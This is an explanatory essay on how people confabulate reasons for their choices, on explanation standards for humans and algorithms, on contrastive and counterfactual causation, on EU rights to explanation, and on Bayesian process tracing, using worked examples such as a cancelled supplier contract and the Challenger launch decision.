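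People also cited influences that made no difference. Some students watched a short film while a power saw ran in the hall. Fifty-five per cent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but on average they rated it no lower than students who watched in quiet.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices as an outsider would, from general beliefs about what usually causes such choices, rather than from a memory of how they made them. In one test, a description of a filthy cot made no measurable difference to the emotional impact of a passage from a novel, but most people who read the description said it had increased the impact. People whose version left it out predicted almost the same effect that the others reported.

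On this view, people give accurate reasons when the real influence is easy to notice and is something they expect to matter. A shopper who says she bought the cheapest stockings because of their price is probably right, but someone who prefers a pair because she looked at it last is less likely to know that this is why.

### What the critics disputed

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their evidence. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Participants may also have named a more important cause than the one the researchers were studying. If the word pairs raised the share of students answering "Tide" from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of the students who gave that answer would have given it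 anyway, and for them "my mother uses it" could be the right explanation.

The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report, and that some of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. They reanalysed a related experiment and found clear evidence that its participants had some access to their reasons. They recommended studying when people have such access instead of arguing about whether they have it.

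In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned whether the stockings survey showed that anyone was mistaken about their reasons. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and switches whenever the next pair seems at least as good. She will tend to choose a pair on the right, but she is judging quality at each step. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that a habit of shopping around might explain the result. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptical readings of the case are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal.

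If the critics are right, "it seemed the best quality" was the shopper's motivating reason, and the pair's position was a cause she never considered. Her judgement was mistaken because the pairs were identical, but people can act on mistaken beliefs, as the library director did when she closed early because of a faulty visitor count.

### A shovel for the chicken shed

To catch someone confabulating, a researcher needs independent evidence of why the person acted. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga had such evidence for patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. In these patients, a picture flashed to one side of the visual field reaches only the opposite half of the brain, and usually only the left half can speak.

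In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that produces speech had not received the image of the snow, so he gave a plausible reason based on the claw.

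This is very strong evidence that a person can sincerely give a false reason without hesitating. But it comes from a small number of patients who had major brain surgery, so we can't use it to estimate how often other people do the same.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test people without brain injuries. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

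Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Even counting swaps they identified in interviews afterwards, they detected no more than 26 per cent. Swaps between similar faces were no harder to notice than swaps between dissimilar ones, though people with unlimited time to choose did somewhat better. Johansson and colleagues called this failure "choice blindness".

Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the rejected face had, so it could not have been their reason for choosing the other. Others described the face they had actually picked, for instance praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn-looking woman. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have noticed such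 a trick.

In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched jams and teas that people had just chosen. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

These experiments are better evidence of confabulation than the stockings survey, because the researchers knew what each person had chosen. But missing a swap is primarily a failure to remember which face one picked. Someone could have known exactly why she preferred a face and then forgotten which one it was among 15 pairs. The choices also had no consequences, so participants had little reason to check them.

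### Did people notice and keep quiet?

Participants may also have noticed the swap without mentioning it. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said interviews afterwards showed that the effect was real and that people had not simply been afraid to say something odd was happening. Later experiments cast doubt on this, because many people who said nothing at the time reported a problem when asked.

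*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) describes a replication with 32 people in Singapore. They reported 17 per cent of swaps at the time, close to the original study's 13 per cent. But once they had been asked a general question about problems with the task, 24 of the 32 had reported at least one swap. Among the 87 teenagers in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about a tenth reported a swap immediately and more than half did so later.

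Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in 8 of 30 trials the computer then showed them the one they had not chosen. They reported 56 per cent of these swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. Including the swaps identified this way raised the total to 92 per cent, with few false alarms. Ten people had not mentioned any swaps during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen anyway.

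The sheet alone doesn't prove that people noticed at the time. Someone who remembers discussing a picture of a lake, and now sees that she prefers the forest beside it, could work out only later that the pictures had been swapped. Grassi and colleagues therefore also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Their pupils widened more after swaps than after correct pictures, even when they had not reported the swap. This is good evidence that people registered the mismatch at some level, although pupil size can't show whether they were aware of it.

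Detection also depends heavily on the experiment's design. The 2025 experiment showed each picture for five seconds before asking for reasons and used no sleight of hand, so people had a better chance of noticing a swap than in 2005. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 per cent between sad ones. In *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014), people making one kind of decision about faces detected about two thirds of swaps straight after deciding but 32 per cent after 48 hours.

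The effect is therefore real in some conditions, but the original figure of 13 per cent probably underestimates how many people noticed. People who noticed and still defended the wrong picture were not confabulating, because they knew the reasons they gave were not their real ones. An employee who defends a decision she knows she didn't make may be doing the same, and a questioner would struggle to tell her from a colleague who believes the reasons he gives.

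### When self-reports are accurate

Better questions may help people identify their own reasons. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment with 30 people. For one swap per participant, they held a guided interview of 17 to 45 minutes before the participant saw the photograph again. The interviewer took the participant back through the moment of choice, asking questions such as what they had looked at first and what happened next, but never why they had chosen a face. One participant described looking at the whole face and then concentrating on the mouth.

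People detected 20 of 25 swapped photographs (80 per cent) after a guided interview, compared with 16 of 48 (33 per cent) without one. The difference is large for such a small experiment, but the interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped and might have unintentionally encouraged detection. Spending half an hour recalling a face could also improve someone's memory of it without revealing why they had liked it. The experiment is convincing evidence that people can recover more about a choice than they offer at first, but weaker evidence that what they recover is their reason.

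In 1980, Herbert Simon, who proposed satisficing, and the psychologist Anders Ericsson reached a compatible conclusion. They argued that people can report fairly well what they are thinking about while they work on a problem, but are less reliable when they explain afterwards why they did something. A manager choosing a supplier could say that she is comparing delivery times. A month later, she would probably have to guess how much delivery times had mattered compared with price.

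People therefore seem most reliable about what they consciously considered, especially when asked soon afterwards about a particular occasion. They are least reliable about how much each consideration mattered, and about influences they don't expect to matter, such as an item's position. Petitmengin and colleagues' results suggest that asking "why?" straight away encourages people to justify a choice before they have remembered how they made it.

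### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) apply this kind of evidence to computer systems that help decide who gets a loan or parole. Proposals for regulating these systems often require access to their internal workings. Nobody makes a similar demand of a judge, who gives a few pages of reasons while the process that led to them remains hidden. The judge may not know what influenced the sentence, or may have settled on the outcome first and then looked for a precedent. Zerilli and colleagues consider this double standard hard to justify.

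They think both people and machines should explain decisions in terms of the considerations that mattered. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for its cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. She could act on that explanation, but not on a list of millions of numbers from inside the system. They accept stricter rules where more is at stake, provided the rules apply equally to people and machines. They would probably also allow a higher standard for machines that became much more accurate and less biased than people.

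Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard of transparency for machines than for people. Their main example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. Software had pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor reported that it was too high. The fault investigators most needed to find was the design's heavy reliance on a single sensor, and an explanation that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would leave that out. Engineers can inspect such a design and change it, and they are responsible for it in a way that nobody is responsible for the wiring of a judge's brain.

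In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill gives a different reason for treating machines more strictly. Human thinking is hidden, but it is fairly similar from one person to the next, and people have long experience of how it goes wrong. AI systems vary more and change faster, so their hidden processes could produce unexpected kinds of harm. Two decision makers can be equally hard to understand without being equally safe, so Zerilli and colleagues' comparison doesn't resolve this worry.

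Many people object to secrecy in algorithms but accept it from doctors and recruiters. This may also be because they overestimate how well they understand human decision makers, an explanation Young (2022) attributes to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. If they are right, part of the double standard comes from a mistake about people, though that wouldn't undermine the argument that designers should be able to inspect what they build.

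### Inspecting an organization

Suppose a council panel reads six bids for a building contract and tends to prefer whichever it reads last. A member could sincerely write that the winning bid had the best plan for the site. Requiring a longer explanation from her would not reveal the effect of the reading order, because she doesn't know about it. Zerilli and colleagues' argument therefore counts against demanding a complete record of everyone's motives, since people can't supply one.

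Having several people on the panel may not solve the problem. Panel members can ask each other for reasons, but Zerilli and colleagues point out that people sometimes accept a reason with almost no content. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and others, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person added "because I have to make copies". Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that a public committee might be more demanding than people in a queue.

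But the council can keep the bids, the scores and the order in which members read the bids. It can also give each member a different order and compare the scores of bids read first with those of bids read last. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position similarly, by counting the choices of 52 people, none of whom could have reported it. This method works best for decisions that an organization makes often, because a company that closes one plant in twenty years has no other closures to compare it with.

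Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument about design applies here too. The library could have discovered the knocked sensor by comparing the door counter with evening loans, but the director could not have discovered it by examining her motives more carefully. The library could then have repaired the sensor and required a second source of figures before changing its hours. Its managers can reasonably be expected to do this because they control how information reaches the director. Hill's argument supports the same conclusion, since organizations differ from each other more than human minds do and can change their procedures in a week.

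But the people in an organization have a claim to privacy that a sensor does not. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention privacy as another possible reason for asking less of people than of machines, but don't develop it. Requiring the director to record every private doubt would intrude on her, and she would probably start writing for whoever might read the record. Requiring the library to keep the figures she received, with their dates and sources, would avoid most of that intrusion and would have been more likely to reveal the broken counter.

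## What can be asked when nobody decided?

The faulty door counter helps explain why the library closes early on Fridays, although the director never knew about the fault. An investigator can look for causes like this even when nobody made a decision and there is no motive to find. But every outcome has many causes, most of which don't interest the person asking. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed more precise questions that help an investigator choose among these causes.

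### A contract that nobody decided to end

Suppose a university's purchasing office scores its suppliers out of 100. When a contract comes up for renewal, the office's software ends it if the supplier's latest score is under 60 and nobody objects by Friday. Otherwise the contract runs for another six months.

Supplier A, a self-employed piano tuner, scored 58. The reviewer who would have objected was on leave, and nobody else opened the list. On Friday evening the software sent the tuner a letter ending his contract. Supplier B, a printing firm, scored 57, but its contract was not due for another four months.

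Nobody in the office decided to end the tuner's contract. The clerk who entered his score was only recording late visits, and the reviewer didn't know he was on the list. A manager had decided to write the rule three years earlier because weak contracts kept renewing when nobody got round to ending them. But as with Intel's rule for factory capacity, that was a reason for having the rule, not for ending this particular contract.

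### Why this rather than that?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that the answer to a why-question depends on which alternatives the person asking has in mind. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* illustrates this with the question of why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" may explain why he ate it rather than leaving it on the tree, but not why he chose an apple rather than some other fruit. The question could also be why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it. Van Fraassen called the set of alternatives the contrast class. Philosophers call each alternative a foil and call what happened the fact.

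Another philosopher, Peter Lipton, proposed a test for a good answer, the Difference Condition. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, quotes it: to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q".

Suppose the tuner asks why he lost his contract when the printing firm kept its own. His contract ended partly because it was due for renewal, and the firm's was not. His low score was also a cause, but it can't explain this contrast because the firm's score was even lower.

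The answer depends on the foil. Suppose the tuner had scored 59 at his last renewal, in the spring, and kept his contract because the reviewer objected.

| Question | Answer | What does not answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why end the contract rather than renew it? | He scored under 60 and nobody objected by Friday | The printing firm's renewal date |
| Why A rather than B? | A's contract was due and B's was not | A's score, since B's was lower |
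| Why now rather than in the spring? | The reviewer was away this time | A's score, since it was under 60 both times |
| Why now rather than next month? | The renewal date fell this week | The reviewer's opinion of the tuner |

All these answers are true, and none of them includes anyone's reason for ending the contract. An investigator could check most of them against the score sheet, the contract and the leave calendar. David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. An investigator can use the foil to choose which information to give.

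The similarities between two cases matter too. Both the tuner and the printing firm had scored under 60, so the renewal date explains why only the tuner lost his contract. If the firm had scored 80, its contract would have been safe even if it had been due for renewal, and the date would not explain the difference. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), which restates Lipton's condition in formal logic, similarly finds that citing a difference may not be enough and proposes further conditions that also cover similarities.

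### What would have happened otherwise?

These answers rely on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. An outcome depends counterfactually on an event if it would not have happened without that event. Lawyers call such an event a but-for cause. The tuner's low score, the renewal date and the reviewer's absence are all but-for causes of his losing the contract, because he would have kept it if any one of them had been different.

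The claim about the reviewer is the hardest to establish. Nobody can rerun the week with her at her desk, the way engineers can sometimes rerun an AI agent. Her objection in the spring is good evidence that she would have objected again, and an unsent note defending the tuner would be better evidence. Researchers can weigh such clues with process tracing, which tests rival causal accounts of a single case against detailed evidence.

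The but-for test gives odd results when something else would have produced the same outcome. Suppose the finance department also has a program that every Monday cancels any renewed contract with a score under 60, even if someone objected. If the reviewer had been at work, she would have saved the contract on Friday, but the tuner would still have lost it on Monday. Her absence is therefore no longer a but-for cause of the loss, although it is clearly part of how he lost the contract.

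The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that can deal with such cases. It starts with a model, which consists of variables and equations for how they affect each other. In this example, R is 1 if the reviewer is at work and 0 if she is away. F is 1 if the Friday rule ends the contract, M is 1 if the Monday program ends it, and E is 1 if it has ended by Tuesday. Taking the tuner's score and renewal date as given, the equations are:

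F = 1 − R

M = 1 − F

E = max(F, M)

In fact, R was 0, so F was 1, M was 0 and E was 1. Changing R to 1 changes F to 0 and M to 1, so E stays at 1.

*A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) restates Halpern's 2015 version of the definition. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome would not have happened without the event when we hold some of the other facts fixed as they actually were. The cause must also have no unnecessary parts. The Monday program did not cancel the tuner's contract, because the contract had already ended, so M was 0. If we hold M at 0 and change R to 1, F becomes 0 and so does E. The reviewer's absence was therefore an actual cause of the tuner losing the contract.

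A version of Tim Miller's definition incorporates Lipton's idea. According to *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023), a contrastive cause is a pair of values for the same variables. In the tuner's case, the pair could be scores of 58 and 60.

### When either cause would have been enough

An outcome is overdetermined if two causes were present and either would have been enough. Suppose the tuner had also let his insurance lapse, and the software ends a contract for that too. Then neither the lapse nor the low score is a but-for cause, because the other would have ended the contract anyway.

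The three main versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition give different results for this case. In the 2015 version, the low score and the lapse together are the cause, and each is only part of it, while in the two earlier versions each is a cause by itself. In all three versions, every but-for cause is a cause, as Halpern shows in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes these definitions as by far the most influential accounts of causation, but mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on them.

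The disagreement makes little practical difference to the tuner. Under any version, raising his score would not have saved the contract unless he had also renewed his insurance. But an investigator won't find a single factor that made the difference, and will give the tuner bad advice if she stops at the first sufficient cause.

### How much did each person's action matter?

In the Halpern-Pearl definition, an event either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a measure of how close the outcome came to depending on a particular person's act:

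degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the outcome depend on that act. Suppose a committee of eleven had voted on whether to end the tuner's contract. If all eleven voted to end it, no member could have changed the result alone. A member's vote would have been decisive only if five of the others had switched sides, making the vote 6 to 5. So k is 5 and each member's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote was 6 to 5 to end it, each of the six was decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five who voted to keep him have a degree of 0.

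The six members' degrees add up to 6, so these degrees aren't shares of a total. They also depend on what the model allows to vary. If one member persuaded the other ten, that member's degree would still be 1/6 in a model containing only the votes. It would be 1 in a model that also included the persuasion, provided the others would otherwise have voted to keep the tuner.

Halpern discusses a related case in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), in which two voters support the same side, one controlling 1,000 votes and the other a single vote. If the first voter has to cast all 1,000 votes the same way, the single vote could never matter. But if the first voter could split them evenly, that one change would make the single vote decisive, giving it a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

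The formula also applies when nobody voted. The reviewer's absence has a degree of 1, because her objection alone would have saved the contract under the office's original rule. Suppose instead that three reviewers could have objected, the rule required two objections, and none of them responded. One reviewer's silence would have mattered only if another had objected, so k is 1 and each silence has a degree of 1/2.

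None of these numbers depends on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore defined a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person could have expected to have, given what they believed. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives the example of ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one of them has a live bullet, and they don't know which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

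Similarly, suppose the reviewer thought there was a 5 per cent chance that her leave would cost a supplier a contract she wanted to save. Her degree of blame is then 0.05, although her degree of responsibility turned out to be 1. She may still have been wrong not to find someone to cover for her, because even a small risk can be worth guarding against.

### Structures that make an outcome likely

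Sometimes the details of a case hardly matter, because the outcome would probably have come about some other way. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit used the term "program explanation" for an explanation that cites what made the outcome likely regardless of those details. Suppose a sealed flask cracks as the water in it boils. A few particular molecules broke the glass, but if they had missed, others would soon have broken it. The heat of the water explains the crack because, at that temperature, some molecules were almost certain to hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit argue in *Program Explanation* (2024), first published in 1990, that a property can be relevant to an effect in this way without producing it.

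The buying office is an example. Suppose that each year 40 contracts the reviewer would want to keep come up for renewal with a score under 60. She is away for a tenth of the year and nobody covers for her, so the office will lose four of these suppliers a year on average. If the renewal dates are independent of each other and of her leave, the chance of losing none is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. The office is therefore almost certain to lose at least one supplier she would have kept, and the timing of her leave determines which.

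This would be a good answer for an auditor who asks why the office keeps losing adequate suppliers. But because both firms worked under the same rule, it is a poor answer for the tuner, who asks why he lost his contract and the printing firm did not.

Some philosophers doubt that a structure is causally relevant just because the outcome stays the same when the details vary. An investigator can partly answer this objection by asking what would happen if the structure changed. If a deputy covered the reviewer's leave, or if the software renewed contracts unless someone intervened, almost all of these losses would stop. The auditor could recommend either change without knowing the full history of any one contract.

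### Limits of these questions

A true answer can mislead when the person giving it is free to choose the foil. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) notes that one fact may have several foils, and that the causes explaining it relative to one foil will not generally explain it relative to another. If the tuner asks why he lost his contract, the office could truthfully reply that his was due and the printing firm's was not. That reply would draw his attention away from the reviewer's absence. An investigator can reduce this risk by agreeing on the foil with the person asking before looking for an answer. But no causal model can determine which comparison ought to matter to that person.

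Other outcomes depend on small accidents. Suppose the office deducts three points for each late visit, and the tuner was late once because of a puncture. Without the puncture, he would have scored 61 and kept his contract. The puncture is a but-for cause, just as the rule is, and so is the nail that caused it. An investigator might never discover the nail, and the office could learn almost nothing from it.

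It would be more useful to ask why one late visit could end a contract. It could because the rule has a sharp cut-off, and only one person made a habit of checking suppliers who fell just below it. This explanation holds whatever made the tuner late.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, people can sometimes demand an explanation of a decision that software made or influenced. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to information about the logic of certain automated decisions, but it mentions a right to an explanation of the decision itself only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. Legal scholars therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR provided that right, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts.

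The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, gave a clearer answer in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to an explanation that made it possible to understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, but did not have to reveal its algorithm. A firm that objects that the information is a trade secret must give it to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

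The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives the example of telling an applicant that a bank would have approved a loan $16,000 smaller. Such an explanation can go out of date. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that an applicant may be two years older by the time she has followed the advice, and the bank's model may then give a different result.

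Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organization that used an AI system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that are based on certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The person must also consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

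Under the text of the Act, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, left the article and its date unchanged. But it postponed other parts of the Act until 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. These parts include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). It is therefore unclear how far people can rely on Article 86 before then. A transitional provision may also exclude many systems already in use by December 2027 unless their designs change significantly.

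Neither law requires an organization to report anyone's motive. The GDPR's rules cover decisions that software makes without human involvement, so "decision" there includes more than commitments people make. An organization covered by those rules could not refuse to explain an outcome by saying that nobody decided it.

The piano tuner probably could not use Article 86, because a fixed cut-off written by people is not normally an AI system. As a self-employed person, he might be able to use the GDPR if the software ended his contract without human involvement. The office could then tell him that he would have kept the contract with a score of 60. That would help him challenge the score, but he would also need to know that the reviewer was away to understand why he lost the contract now and not in the spring.

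## How can a causal history be rebuilt from records?

The piano tuner would probably have kept his contract if his reviewer had been at work, but nobody can repeat that week to check. Investigators of organizations usually can't repeat events either, so they have to work from letters, minutes, drafts and people's memories. In process tracing, an investigator sets out rival accounts of how an outcome came about, works out which records should exist at each step if each account is true, and then looks for those records.

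An account needs a causal mechanism, the sequence of people, objects and activities through which a cause produces its effect. "The plant closed because it was losing money" gives a cause but leaves an investigator little to look for. A version with a mechanism might be "The accountants noticed the losses, the finance director reported them, and the board voted for closure because of the report." Each step could have left a record, and an investigator who learns that the report never reached the board has good reason to doubt the account.

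The directors who closed the plant recorded that it was unprofitable and beyond repair. Those findings may have led them to close it, or the directors may have settled on closure over dinner and ordered the findings afterwards. The minutes are consistent with both explanations, so an investigator has to look at what happened before the meeting. If the sale of the site was under way before the engineer had inspected the plant, for example, it would be harder to believe that the findings led to the closure.

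### Four kinds of test

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests of an explanation. They differ in how much the explanation is strengthened by finding a piece of evidence and how much it is weakened by not finding it.

| Test | Evidence about the plant | If it is there | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The chair had complained about the plant for years | The dinner account gains a little | The dinner account loses a little |
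| Hoop | The engineer's report reached the directors before they voted | The findings account survives, though they could have ordered the report for show | The findings account is in serious trouble |
| Smoking gun | Before the engineer's visit, the chair asked the secretary to draft reasons for closing | The dinner account gains a great deal | Little changes, because few people write such requests down |
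| Doubly decisive | The directors' draft resolution changed when the engineer corrected his report | The findings account gains a great deal and the dinner account nearly fails | The reverse |

The doubly decisive test in this example is possible only because the engineer happens to make a mistake, first reporting that the plant is repairable and then correcting the report a week before the vote. The draft resolution should have changed from keeping the plant open to closing it if the findings mattered, but should have called for closure throughout if the directors had settled the matter at dinner a month earlier. Evidence this good is rare, so investigators usually have to combine weaker tests.

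The strength of a test also depends on what else the investigator knows. A report dated after the vote seems to rule out the explanation that its findings led to the decision, unless the investigator knows that the engineer usually telephoned his results ahead. In that case, the date is only weak evidence against the explanation.

### How much should one memo count?

Evidence varies in strength by degrees, and Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of new evidence, allows for this. A probability here measures how confident someone should be in a claim, given what they know. For rival accounts A and B and a piece of evidence E:

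odds of A against B after E = odds before E × (probability of E if A is true ÷ probability of E if B is true)

Suppose the investigator starts with even odds and then finds a memo about the plant's losses, which the finance director wrote a month before the vote. She thinks there is a 0.8 probability of such a memo if the findings led to the closure. If the directors had decided at dinner, she puts it at 0.2, since the finance director might still have written one for show. The odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the findings account, and its probability is

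(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The result also depends on the starting odds. If the investigator had known these directors well enough to give the findings account only a 10 per cent chance, the same memo would have raised that chance to about 31 per cent.

In *Bayesian Answers*, Humphreys and Jacobs treat Van Evera's tests as regions on a continuous scale. In one example, the chance of finding a clue is 99.9 per cent if a hypothesis is true and 33.3 per cent if it is false. Finding the clue triples the odds in favour of the hypothesis, but failing to find it multiplies the odds against it by 667.

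They also show that a powerful clue may not be worth searching for. A clue could be 99 times more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. But if the chance of finding it is below 10 per cent even when the hypothesis is true, a search will usually turn up nothing and teach the investigator very little. The chair's request to the secretary is probably a clue like this.

### Counting the same evidence twice

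Suppose the minutes of the board meeting repeat the memo's figures. If the secretary copied them from the memo, they would appear in the minutes whichever account was true, so the minutes add no evidence and the probability of the findings account should stay at 80 per cent. An investigator who treated the minutes as fresh evidence, with the same probabilities as the memo, would multiply the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, and wrongly raise the probability to 94 per cent.

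The investigator should instead ask how likely the minutes are, given that the memo exists. She might put this at 0.9 on the findings account and 0.6 on the dinner account, because directors who had already decided might not have bothered to discuss the figures. The odds in favour of the findings account then rise from 4:1 to 6:1, which is a probability of about 86 per cent.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, give the example of an official who tells an interviewer in December a story much like one a newspaper printed in May. The interview can't have influenced the article, but the official may have got the story from the article, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

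They also recommend counting as evidence only that a particular person said something, not that what they said is true. Suppose a president's adviser says that Congress agreed to negotiate a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. If the president's staff had bribed members of Congress, the adviser would have a motive to tell the same story.

### Where do the numbers come from?

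Fairfield and Charman favour Bayesian reasoning but accept that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning a complicated document into a precise probability. They tried the method on a 2005 reform in Chile, in which the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that mostly benefited the rich. Analysing six pieces of evidence took more space than Fairfield's original article, which had covered this reform and three other cases. They warn that numbers can make vague judgements look precise, and that when the evidence is mixed, a small change in the numbers can reverse the conclusion.

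The Chilean case also shows that the strength of evidence depends on which rival explanation it is compared against. Fairfield's explanation was that the president had publicly linked the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign, which made defending it politically damaging for the right. Members of the governing coalition said they had considered ending the subsidy several times before, but had given up because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged that this testimony multiplied the odds of Fairfield's explanation by 1,000 relative to one based on Chile's tradition of consensus, since the country's institutions had not changed. It only doubled the odds relative to the explanation that wealthy Chileans had less to lose by 2005. They suggest treating a factor of about 1,000 as decisive, so the finance director's memo, with a factor of four, is much too weak.

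Humphreys's guide *Process tracing* objects that investigators who simply choose their probabilities have not justified them. It recommends deriving the probabilities from an explicit causal model, preferably one updated with data from many cases. Such updating is easier for loan refusals than for rare events such as plant closures.

An investigator who has confirmed every event in a story may still have little evidence that one event led to the next. In one of these models, a possible cause is connected to an outcome through three intermediate events, and each link has an average effect of one third. If the investigator knows only that the possible cause and the outcome both occurred, the probability that the first caused the second is 2.4 per cent. The explanation fails if any intermediate event did not happen, but confirming all three raises the probability to only 6.2 per cent, because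 each could have happened for another reason.

A defender of the numbers can reply that investigators make these judgements anyway. *A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett 2022) quotes Humphreys as saying that Bayesian analysis makes them more transparent. This seems the best argument for the method, because two people who disagree about the plant could find out whether they differ over the directors' honesty or the secretary's habits, even if neither trusts the final percentage.

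### The launch of Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from one of its booster rockets because the rubber O-rings sealing a joint had failed. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers overruled them during a teleconference with NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

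A presidential commission found that O-ring damage had been occurring for years, that NASA was under heavy pressure to stay on schedule, and that its managers had broken internal rules. According to *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), the press and public concluded from this that managers had knowingly gambled and had broken rules to launch on time.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, chose to study the Challenger launch decision because she expected to find misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined three of the most controversial alleged violations and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, one source of confusion was NASA's formal procedure for granting waivers, which members of the commission took to mean that managers had recklessly waived requirements.

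Vaughan then set the launch aside and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. She had access to over 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 per cent of the interviewees had never testified before the commission. She also obtained the engineers' risk assessments for every shuttle launch.

She called what she found the normalization of deviance. Engineers could inspect the O-rings only after a flight. When they found damage, they analysed it, made changes and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable. The shuttle kept returning safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement, and they came to expect damage that had once surprised them. Each step was defensible given the one before, as with the museum's shrinking hours.

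### What separates the two accounts

Some of the best-known facts about Challenger fit both explanations. Managers would have kept flying with damaged O-rings whether they were gambling or believed the damage was acceptable. Schedule pressure doesn't distinguish between them either, since nobody disputes that it existed.

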